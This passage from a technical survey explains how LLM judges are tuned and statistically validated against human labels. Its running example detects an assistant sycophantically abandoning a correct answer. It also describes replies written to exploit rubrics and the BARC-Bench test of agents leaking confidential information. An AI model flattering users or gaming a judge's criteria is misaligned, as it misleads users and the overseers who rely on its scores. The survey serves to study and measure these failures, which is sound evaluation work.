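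The scored example made almost no difference once Lail and Markham averaged eight scores. However, GPT-5.4 had scored that example itself, so it carried little information about how people score. An example with a human score can convey a standard that is hard to put into words. In the running example, the researcher could include the reply "Canberra is the official answer, but you may well be right" with the label people gave it.

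*AutoMetrics* chooses such examples by dividing the labelled texts into five groups by score and sampling from each group. It tries five sets of examples and keeps the set that brings the judge's scores closest to the human scores. When rating how wordy chat replies are, a Qwen3-32B judge with examples reached a Kendall's tau of 0.432 with human ratings, compared with 0.234 for a judge with a generated rubric and no examples.

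Some researchers tune a judge with very few labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled items to supply examples and 10 to check the result. Average closeness to human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Scores could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so that gain equals little more than one half-point correction per dimension across the ten items.

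### Automatic prompt search

Instead of writing every prompt by hand, the researcher can have a program propose and test them. One widely used program is MIPROv2, which is part of DSPy, a software library for building systems out of language-model calls. For a judge, it works as follows:

1. It runs the judge on random labelled items and keeps those that the judge gets right as possible examples. By default, each set of examples has up to four of these and up to four taken directly from the labelled data.
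2. A language model writes several candidate instructions. Its prompt contains a summary of the data, a summary of the program, the examples from step 1 and a random tip such as "be concise".
3. The program tries combinations of instructions and examples, by default on 35 labelled items at a time. A statistical model uses the results so far to choose promising combinations to try next.
4. At regular intervals, the program tests the combination with the best average on the whole validation set, which is the part of the labelled data reserved for comparing prompts. It returns the combination that did best there.

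In symbols, it looks for

$$(u^*, E^*) = \arg\max_{u,\,E}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu\big(J(x_i;u,E),\,h_i\big)$$

Here *u* is an instruction, *E* is a set of examples, $h_i$ is the human label for item $x_i$, and $\mu$ measures how well the judge's verdict matches that label. The program never tries every combination, so it may miss the best one.

Step 1 has a drawback for the running example. If the judge always overlooks the user's reason, it will get the atlas conversations wrong, so they can enter the prompt only through the items taken directly from the labelled data. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, which introduced the original MIPRO, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) found that good examples often brought the largest gains, but that instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules. Judging whether the assistant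 gave way is such a task, because the verdict depends on whether the user gave a reason.

MIPROv2 also writes all its instructions before the search begins, so it can't improve them in response to the judge's mistakes. GEPA, a newer program, revises its prompts during the search. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) describes how it works. GEPA picks an earlier prompt, runs it on a few items, and has a language model read the inputs, reasoning, outputs and any feedback before revising the prompt. If the revision does better on those items, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set. It keeps prompts that are best on different items, even if their averages are lower, so that a prompt that handles atlas conversations well isn't discarded before it can be improved.

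*GEPA* (2025) reports an aggregate gain of 13.33% over the starting prompts across six tasks and two models, compared with 5.64% for MIPROv2. Gains on other tasks don't guarantee a better judge, though.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, provide more direct evidence. They tuned a G-Eval prompt on human ratings of bias, toxicity and personalisation in shopping conversations. The judge scored 500 turns in order, and they retuned it up to six times, using only the turns it had already scored. They tested GEPA, rubric rewriting, two ways of selecting examples, and SIMBA, which adds rules and examples drawn from earlier results. No method was best for both judge models.

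They then abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after turn 214. For one type of stream, the table shows how much the tuned prompts reduced GPT-5.4-nano's average error compared with the original G-Eval prompt.

| Tuning method | Just before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| GEPA, then example selection | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Rubric rewriting | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
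| SIMBA, then rubric rewriting | 57.9% | 6.8% | 34.0% |

Rubric rewriting did best before the change, but after the change it made the judge worse than the untuned prompt until the judge was tuned further. These results are medians of only three runs. Kleinkop and colleagues also averaged three human ratings for each turn, apparently one per property, so a tuned judge could match the average while confusing bias with toxicity.

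### Rewriting the rubric

When *PromptOps* rewrites the rubric, it leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. A stronger model reads a limited number of labelled cases and writes 12 rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The program tests these and the current rubric on the same small batch and keeps the best.

A revised rubric can look better than it is, which is a good reason to test it on texts before accepting it. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to good rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then had to identify the better rubric. For health conversations, it was right 40% of the time when comparing the rubrics themselves and 91% when comparing replies written to satisfy them. The experiment used no human labels.

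The PReMISE framework of Roy and colleagues audits a rubric for weaknesses and then repairs them. The audit checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether the verdicts are reliable and match human preferences, and whether a bad reply can get a high score. To test the last of these, one model writes 500 replies per criterion that aim for a high score while violating the criterion's purpose. A reply counts as an exploit if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirms the violation.

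Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with rubrics from five other automatic methods. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four sets of human preferences. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among three judges and is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

| Rubric source | Alpha | Unstable verdicts | Exploits | Match with human preferences |
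|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, unrepaired | 0.531 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected criteria | 0.499 | 24.1% | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, rewritten criteria | 0.519 | 27.4% | 36.0% | 64.9% |

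No source was best on everything. Auto-Rubric leads three of these columns, but judges using its rubrics often disagreed with each other, and in one dataset its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average.

The last two rows show separate repairs of the same rubrics. For the "selected" version, Roy and colleagues kept only criteria on which the reply that people preferred usually scored higher, and left their wording unchanged. This raised the match with human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. For the "rewritten" version, a model revised the criteria using examples of the judge's mistakes, for instance by limiting when a criterion applies or capping the score of replies with a certain fault. The program accepted a revision only if, on separate development data, it reduced exploits without lowering agreement. Exploits fell from 46.4% to 36.0% and alpha hardly changed, but the match with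 human preferences did not improve.

The exploit rates are rough, because people agreed with only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model confirmed. The selected criteria also didn't help every judge. Qwen3-32B matched human preferences less well with them than with no rubric.

The greater risk for a new property comes from selecting criteria based on which reply people preferred overall, as Roy and colleagues did. If the researcher in the running example did that, they might keep a criterion about politeness and drop one about sticking to a correct answer, because many people like an assistant that agrees with them. The tuning labels must be for the property itself.

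### Fitting a regression over several judges

A researcher who can't tell which of several criteria matters most can keep them all and learn their weights from the labels. *AutoMetrics* does this in four stages:

1. **Generate.** A language model compares texts with high and low human scores and writes evaluators based on the differences. By default there are ten judges with a single criterion each, five with full rubrics, one with labelled examples and one tuned with MIPROv2.
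2. **Retrieve.** The program adds these to a bank of 48 existing measures and searches their descriptions for the 30 most relevant to the task.
3. **Regress.** It scores the labelled texts with all 30, fits a regression, keeps the five with the largest weights and fits it again. It then drops any generated judge with a negative weight.
4. **Report.** It produces a summary of the chosen measures, their weights and their correlations with the human labels.

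The regression is partial least squares. Let *X* be the table of scores, rescaled so that every measure has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *y* be the human labels. The method looks for the weights *w* whose combined score varies most closely with the labels:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

With one combined score, each judge's weight is proportional to its correlation with the labels. If three judges have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A reply with rescaled scores of 1, −0.5 and 2 then gets 0.8 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5, and a final step converts this to the human scale. This method is more stable than ordinary regression when there are many similar judges and few labels, but two judges that measure nearly the same thing both get full weight.

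The main experiment compared *AutoMetrics* with a plain judge given the human annotators' original instructions. The table shows Kendall's tau with the human labels, averaged over five runs.

| Task and human labels | GPT-4o-mini, plain | GPT-4o-mini, *AutoMetrics* | Qwen3-32B, plain | Qwen3-32B, *AutoMetrics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences, 1–100 | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
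| Chat helpfulness, 1–5 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions, good or bad | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions, accepted or not | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans, 1–5 | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

*AutoMetrics* did better in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is travel planning with GPT-4o-mini, where its scores had no useful relation to the human scores. That dataset has only 72 items, 37 of them for training, and the margins of error are wide (±0.17 for *AutoMetrics* and ±0.13 for the plain judge). With so few labels, some of the 30 measures will match the labels by luck. A separate test on travel plans with Qwen3-32B supports this explanation, because leaving out the bank of existing measures raised tau from 0.329 to 0.433.

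On the three datasets large enough to test, performance stopped improving at about 80 labels. For code suggestions, tau levelled off at a low value, so 80 labels don't guarantee a good judge. These labels are only for fitting, so the researcher needs separate ones for testing. Measures built with one model worked worse when another model ran them, so the researcher should repeat the process after changing the judge model.

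An appendix compares the individual kinds of judge before any regression. The table gives their average tau over 31 sets of human labels for Qwen3-32B and 12 sets for GPT-4o-mini.

| Kind of judge | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.206 | 0.411 |
| Single criterion | 0.281 | 0.426 |
| Generated rubric | 0.263 | 0.434 |
| Generated rubric, scored by a Prometheus model | 0.276 | 0.398 |
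| Labelled examples | 0.323 | 0.379 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.287 | 0.456 |

The two columns cover different tasks, so they don't show that GPT-4o-mini is the better judge. The Prometheus average in the Qwen column leaves out ten sets of labels. On the remaining 21, the single criterion averages 0.315, Prometheus 0.276 and G-Eval 0.231. Tuning with MIPROv2 beat the single criterion by only 0.006 in one column and 0.030 in the other, and labelled examples had the highest average with one model and the lowest with the other. A plain single criterion is therefore a strong starting point, and whether tuning improves on it has to be checked for each new property.

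### Why the best of many prompts looks better than it is

All these methods try several versions of a judge and keep the one that agrees best with the labels, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts, each of which labels 80% of conversations correctly. On a sample of 50 labelled conversations, a prompt gets 40 right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}$, or about 2.8. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will get about 45 right on average. The researcher would then report 90% accuracy for a judge that is right 80% of the time on new conversations.

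Prompts for the same judge tend to fail on the same conversations, so their scores differ less by chance. If the correlation between their results is 0.75, the best-scoring prompt's expected advantage from luck is about 5 points instead of 10. Using 200 conversations instead of 50 also roughly halves this advantage.

Giummarra and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the gain that luck alone produces when a program tests *k* candidates on *n* items:

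$$\text{gain from luck} \approx \frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Here $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's. The formula overestimates for small *k*. With 20 independent candidates, it gives 2.45 standard errors, while the exact value is 1.87. Giummarra and colleagues therefore also simulated candidates with no real advantage. The next table compares the median gain in those simulations with their results from tuning prompts for DeepSeek V4 Flash. SkillOpt is a program that edits a page of instructions, and HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several passages.

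| Program and task | Items | Candidates | Gain from luck (points) | Gain during tuning | Gain on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, maths | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, maths | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |

Only the gain that clearly exceeded luck carried over to new items, but even a large gain may not carry over. With another model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA during tuning and lost 3.2 on new questions. These are question-answering tasks, but tuned judges can also score lower on new data. Lail and Markham tuned a blend of scores from a large and a small judge, which reached 83.2% on the tuning data and 80.2% on held-out data. The held-out result was slightly lower than the large judge's result on the full benchmark using a simple average of eight scores.

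### Separate labels for tuning and testing

The remedy is to set aside some labels before tuning and use them only once, to test the finished judge. With 200 labelled conversations, the researcher might use 80 for tuning and 120 for testing. If the winning prompt's true accuracy is 80%, its expected test accuracy is also 80%, however many prompts the researcher tried. The estimate has a standard error of about 3.7 points with 120 test conversations, and a larger test set would make it more precise.

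Any label that influences the choice of prompt belongs to the tuning set. This includes labels on the examples in the prompt and on the validation items that MIPROv2 and GEPA use to compare prompts. Near-copies of a conversation should be kept in the same set, because a judge with an atlas conversation among its examples can easily score a copy that only changes the city. If the researcher revises the prompt after looking at the test results, the next test needs new labels.

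*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tuned a judge prompt on 540 labelled items, using DeepSeek as the judge, and kept another 108 for testing. DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the human labels was 0.555 on the tuning items but only 0.350 on the test items. Kimi K3, with the same prompt, had 0.712 and 0.711, so it became the paper's main judge. Without the 108 test labels, there would have been no sign that DeepSeek's figure on the tuning items was inflated.

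If the researcher has too few labels to set many aside, they can use cross-validation instead. The researcher divides the labels into five parts and repeats the entire search five times, each time tuning on four parts and testing on the fifth. This uses every label for testing but takes five times as much computation, and it measures how well the tuning procedure works on average rather than how good any one prompt is.

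A separate test set removes the effect of lucky selection, but it will reveal the problem that Kleinkop and colleagues found only if it resembles the data the judge will score. If the researcher tunes the judge on geography questions and plans to use it on medical conversations, the test set should consist of medical conversations.

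## What can be proved about an adapted judge

Testing a finished judge on fresh labels shows how well it did on those texts, and the score is not inflated by having picked a prompt that happened to suit the earlier labels. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that an assistant gives way in 20% of conversations, most of which nobody has labelled. Statistical methods can support such claims, but they all need human labels or assumptions about the judge's errors.

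### The same verdicts fit different truths

Suppose the adapted judge in the running example reads 1,000 conversations and flags 240 of them as giving way. In all 1,000, the assistant starts with a correct answer and the user objects without giving a reason, so the right label is always "yes" or "no". Each row of this invented table would produce exactly the same verdicts:

| Conversations where the assistant gives way | True positive rate | True negative rate | Correct flags + false alarms | Judge's accuracy |
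|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76% | 0 + 240 | 76% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% | 160 + 80 | 88% |
| 240 | 100% | 100% | 240 + 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 40% | 92% | 200 + 40 | 66% |
| 760 | 0% | 0% | 0 + 240 | 0% |

A calculation that uses only the verdicts gives the same result in every row, so it can't guarantee any accuracy above 0%. The last row is absurd for a capable model, but even ruling it out requires an assumption about the judge's errors. We also can't tell by common sense which of the other rows is closest to the truth.

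Confidence scores, repeated runs and verdicts from other judges help only with a further assumption, because they could also be the same in every row. For instance, if three judges all did better than chance and made their mistakes independently, we could calculate their error rates from the pattern of their agreement. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges tend to share mistakes.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

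With human labels, the researcher can estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). Let $\theta$ be the share of conversations in which the assistant really gives way and *p* the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of correct ones and false alarms:

$$p = \theta\,\text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

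$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

If the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 and flags 24% of conversations, the corrected rate is (0.24 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.14/0.7, or 20%, as shown in the second row of the table. The formula requires the TPR and TNR to add up to more than 1, and it becomes very unstable as their sum approaches 1.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to LLM judges and add a confidence interval that allows for error in the estimated rates. They simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the judge's raw rate almost never did. They also used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to estimate how often each of six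 older chatbots won comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The intervals again had good coverage but, at 18 to 27 percentage points, were too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new conversations as on the labelled ones. Suppose a second assistant also gives way 20% of the time, but tends to apologise even when it keeps its answer. The judge mistakes some of these apologies for giving way, so its TNR falls to 0.85. It now flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 28% of the conversations. With the old error rates, the correction gives (0.28 − 0.1)/0.7, or 25.7%. The two assistants give way equally often, but their estimated rates differ by 4 points before the correction and by 5.7 points after it, because dividing by 0.7 magnifies the difference.

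Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies. The researcher could do this for replies with and without an apology, but would need enough labels in both groups and would have to know that apologies matter.

### Correcting a rate with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require stable error rates. The researcher has the judge score many conversations and has people label a random sample of the same kind. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as

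$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the judge's verdict and *s* is the human label, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The first term is the judge's rate of "yes" verdicts on *N* unlabelled conversations, and the second is the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on *n* labelled ones. Suppose the judge flags 24% of the large set. In a random sample of 200, people find 41 cases of giving way and the judge flags 47. The judge flags 3 percentage points too many, so the estimate is 24 − 3 = 21%.

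Prediction-powered inference works however the judge makes its mistakes, provided that the labelled conversations are a random sample of the kind the researcher is reporting on. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased when they aren't. Suppose the assistant gives way in half of the labelled conversations because the researcher sought out such cases. With a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9, the judge misses cases in 10% of that set and wrongly flags another 5%, so its rate there is 5 points too low. If the judge flags 24% of the conversations being reported on, prediction-powered inference adds those 5 points and reports 29%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the true rate of 20%, because the judge's error rates haven't changed.

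A poor judge can make the combined estimate noisier than the human labels alone. To prevent this, a refined version gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar s + \lambda\left(\tilde p_N - \tilde p_n\right)$$

Here $\bar s$ is the human rate on the labelled sample, and $\tilde p_N$ and $\tilde p_n$ are the judge's rates on the large set and on that sample. In the example, the best weight is about 0.61, and the estimate is 20.5 + 0.61 × (24 − 23.5), or 20.8%. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, the best weight is 0 and the researcher uses the human rate.

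The next table compares the methods for a true rate of 20%, a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.2 points |

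For this judge, the researcher would get a better estimate from the human labels alone than from the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result for judges whose TPR and TNR are equal. With unlimited judge verdicts and a large labelled set, the correction gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels only if both rates exceed about 85% and the property's true rate isn't too close to 0 or 100%. The correction's main advantage is that one labelled set can be reused for many assistants, but the assumption that the judge's error rates stay constant is most likely to fail in that case.

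### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do much better. Their theorem covers every unbiased estimator that treats the judge as a black box and combines yes-or-no verdicts with a random sample of labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels, the judge can make each label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

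labels. The limit holds even with infinitely many verdicts. Here are three invented cases:

| True rate of giving way | TPR | TNR | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 351 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 250 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 750 |

The same judge is less useful for the assistant that rarely gives way, because false alarms make up most of its flags.

The theorem's best-known consequence is that a judge can at best double the value of the human labels if it agrees with them at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The judge in the second row meets this condition, since it agrees with people 89.5% of the time, while the assistant succeeds (by keeping its answer) 95% of the time. Dorner and colleagues focus on new models that are better at a task than the models judging them.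 In their experiments with judges such as GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B, yes-or-no verdicts doubled the value of the labels only when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

The factor of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. This may be true of the running example, since a model can easily compare two answers with a reference even if it would itself have given in to the user. The third row would then be realistic, and the judge could save nearly three quarters of the labels.

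Agreement alone isn't enough to tell which row applies. A judge that flags a random 5% of conversations agrees with people 90.5% of the time when the true rate is 5%. Its average rate is exactly right, but its verdicts are worthless and save no labels. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 90% agreement can report a rate up to 10 points too high or too low. Two assistants could therefore appear in the wrong order unless their true rates differ by more than 20 points. In one test, they replaced the answer key of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Llama-3-70B's answers. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the ranking of the ten best models changed considerably.

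### Judges with bounded error

A researcher who doesn't know the judge's error rates may still assume limits on them. Suppose the TPR is between 0.75 and 0.85 and the TNR is between 0.85 and 0.95. If the judge flags 24% of a very large set, the true rate must then lie between 13% and 27%. More verdicts won't narrow this range, and it is guaranteed only if the assumed limits are correct.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take such limits from the human labels. They estimate the true rate, TPR and false alarm rate that best explain two sets of data together, a small one with both human labels and judge verdicts and a large one with verdicts only. They restrict the TPR and false alarm rate to ranges that are plausible given the labelled set. For example, if the judge catches 32 of 40 labelled cases of giving way, the TPR has to be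 between about 71% and 86%. The ranges narrow as people label more conversations.

These are 75% intervals, so each has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the true value. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random variation. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all the data alike. A version that groups texts by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. That makes it attractive for a new property with few human labels, but a lower average error doesn't guarantee that any one estimate is close.

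### Letting the judge abstain

The methods so far correct a rate and don't show which verdicts to trust. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let the judge abstain when its confidence is low, and guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people on the remaining texts:

$$P\left(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\lambda$ is the confidence cut-off and $\alpha$ is the share of disagreements the researcher will tolerate. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, rather than with certainty, because the labelled set may be unrepresentative by chance.

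To find the cut-off, the researcher starts with a very high one and looks at the labelled texts above it. Suppose there are 200 and the judge disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%. If $\alpha$ is 10%, this cut-off passes and the researcher tries a lower one. With 16 disagreements, or 8%, the upper limit would be about 11% and the cut-off would fail. The researcher stops at the first failure and keeps the last cut-off that passed.

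Jung and colleagues compared pairs of summaries using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. The cheapest model judged each pair first, and a stronger one took over when the first model's confidence was too low. With 500 human labels and a target of 90% agreement, the models judged 55.7% of the pairs and abstained on the rest. Agreement reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% guaranteed by setting $\delta$ = 0.1. GPT-4-turbo alone, with a cut-off based on the observed disagreement rate instead of its upper limit, judged slightly more pairs but reached the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

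Confidence scores also need care, because the models were far too confident when they reported their own. Jung and colleagues got better scores by running the judge up to five times, each time with labelled examples imitating a different annotator, and averaging its probabilities. The judges then abstained mostly on pairs that people also found hard. People agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on pairs where the judges abstained and 90.2% of the time on the others.

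The guarantee assumes that the labelled texts come from the same source as the new ones. It still held when Jung and colleagues set the cut-off with one group of chatbots and tested it on another, but they didn't test a change of property. They also expect disagreement to rise as confidence falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this isn't always true and trains a separate model to estimate confidence. When it isn't true, the judge would probably abstain more often but keep its guarantee, because the procedure tests the cut-offs in a fixed order. *SCOPE*, another recent method, also lets the user choose an acceptable error rate for comparisons between two replies.

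Suppose the judge in the running example decides 600 of 1,000 conversations, and most of the other 400 contain hedged replies. The rate among the 600 is a poor estimate of the rate among all 1,000, so people have to label the rest or at least a random sample of them. The guarantee also covers overall agreement, not the TPR, so a judge that always answers "no" can satisfy it if the assistant rarely gives way.

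### Whether the judge can stand in for a person

Instead of a fixed level of agreement, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual people. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts, and the test then proceeds as follows:

1. It leaves out one person and measures how closely the judge and that person each match the remaining people on every text.
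2. It counts how often the judge matches them at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the judge.
3. It subtracts an allowance $\varepsilon$ from the person's share, because human labels cost more, and tests whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
4. It repeats this for each person, with a correction for making several comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

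Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the judge and an expert do equally well on 80 of 100 conversations, the judge does better on 5 and the expert on 15. Counting ties for both, the expert's share is 95% and the judge's is 85%. After subtracting $\varepsilon$ (20 points) from the expert's share, the judge's share is higher, and the difference is significant (*p* ≈ 0.01). If the same happens with all three experts, the judge passes, even though it does worse than each expert three times as often as it does better. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough for its price, and the researcher should report $\varepsilon$ along with the result.

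Six models from the time of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 took the test on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. Results varied by property. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, all the models passed for sensitivity, but all failed for four of the other nine properties. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised the average share of SummEval annotators that GPT-4o-mini beat from 0% to 77%.

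The test can't make up for poor labels. If people disagree a lot, the judge will probably fail, so the researcher at least learns that something is wrong. Calderon and colleagues offer a version that compares the judge and several non-experts with a single expert, but warn that weak non-experts can make a judge look good.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What it supports | Human labels | Main assumption |
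|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | An interval for a rate | 200 in Lee and colleagues' simulations | The judge's error rates are the same on labelled and new texts |
| Prediction-powered inference | An interval for a rate | No fixed number; more labels narrow it | The labelled texts are a random sample of the kind in the report |
| Bounded error rates | A rate with a smaller average error | Most useful when there are few | The limits contain the judge's error rates |
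| Selective judging | A minimum level of agreement on the texts judged | 392 to 500 in Jung and colleagues' tests | The labelled and new texts come from the same source |
| Alternative annotator test | Replacing a person with the judge, given an allowance for cost | 50 to 100 texts, each with at least three people | The people are suitable, and the texts are typical |

Each method treats the human labels as the truth, so it establishes only how well that version of the judge agrees with those labellers on that kind of data. If the labellers' definition of the property differs from the researcher's, the interval will be around the wrong rate. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, note that using a single label per item can also hide several valid readings of a criterion.

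### Validation against people and against another model

Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) validated a judge for a new property against human reviewers in *BARC-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents cross unstated safety boundaries while doing ordinary office work, for example by putting the reason for a confidential meeting in a shared calendar. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives a rubric for each task that describes the harmful actions to look for. Three people reviewed 300 records of two agents attempting 30 tasks five times each. The reviewers agreed with one another 93.3% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with their majority 90.0% of the time.

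The judge also agreed with the "unanimous human opinion" 88.3% of the time. If each verdict was either "safe" or "unsafe", the reviewers must have been unanimous on 90% of the records, and the 88.3% must be a share of all the records. In that case, the judge matched about 98% of the unanimous verdicts but sided with the majority in only about one in six of the split cases.

This is good evidence, with some gaps. The reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, which may have raised their agreement with it. Li and colleagues then used the reviewers' feedback to improve the judge, so the 90.0% applies to an earlier version. They also included only Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in the check, and the judge's error rates could differ for the other two agents they evaluated, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

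False alarms matter because the benchmark counts a task as safe only if all five attempts are safe. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe attempts, with independent errors, a perfectly safe agent would pass only about 77% of the tasks (0.95⁵). The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed 72.7%. The overall agreement figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 27.3% is due to unsafe behavior by the agent.

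Some judges' reference labels come from another model instead. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) train language models on documents with added first-person reflections. A model writes these reflections, which are meant to follow a constitution of values, and whether they do is also a new property to judge. For quality control, they used both human review and judge calibration. Suppose, though, that someone checked a judge of such reflections only against another model's labels, and the two agreed on 90% of 820 pairs.

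With 820 pairs, the 95% interval for agreement between the judge and the other model is narrow, at 88% to 92%, but it doesn't measure the judge's agreement with people. If the other model agrees with people on 85% of the pairs, the judge's agreement with people could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. If nobody has measured the other model's agreement with people, the 820 pairs put no limit on the judge's. Both models might accept any reflection that cites an article of the constitution, even one that misapplies it, and labelling 8,000 more pairs in the same way wouldn't reveal this mistake.

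*NepPlural* (2026) reports that several models agreed with one another more than native speakers did when labelling the personas expressed in 300 Nepali comments about migration. Their mean F1 score against the final human labels was only 0.47 to 0.50, because they confidently assigned personas to the 116 comments that people judged to express none. On comments where people did choose a persona, they scored 0.83 to 0.88. Checking the models against each other would not have revealed this problem.

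Model labels can still be useful when the goal is to replace an expensive judge with a cheap one that gives the same verdicts, or when people have checked the model that supplies the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is an intermediate case, because experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality cases and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper describes most of its agreement figures as agreement with a model. A researcher with 820 model-labelled pairs could have people label a random 200 of them and use prediction-powered inference to estimate how often the judge is right. The estimate would use the other model's labels on all the pairs and the human labels to correct for that model's errors.

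## When an adapted judge is a fair baseline

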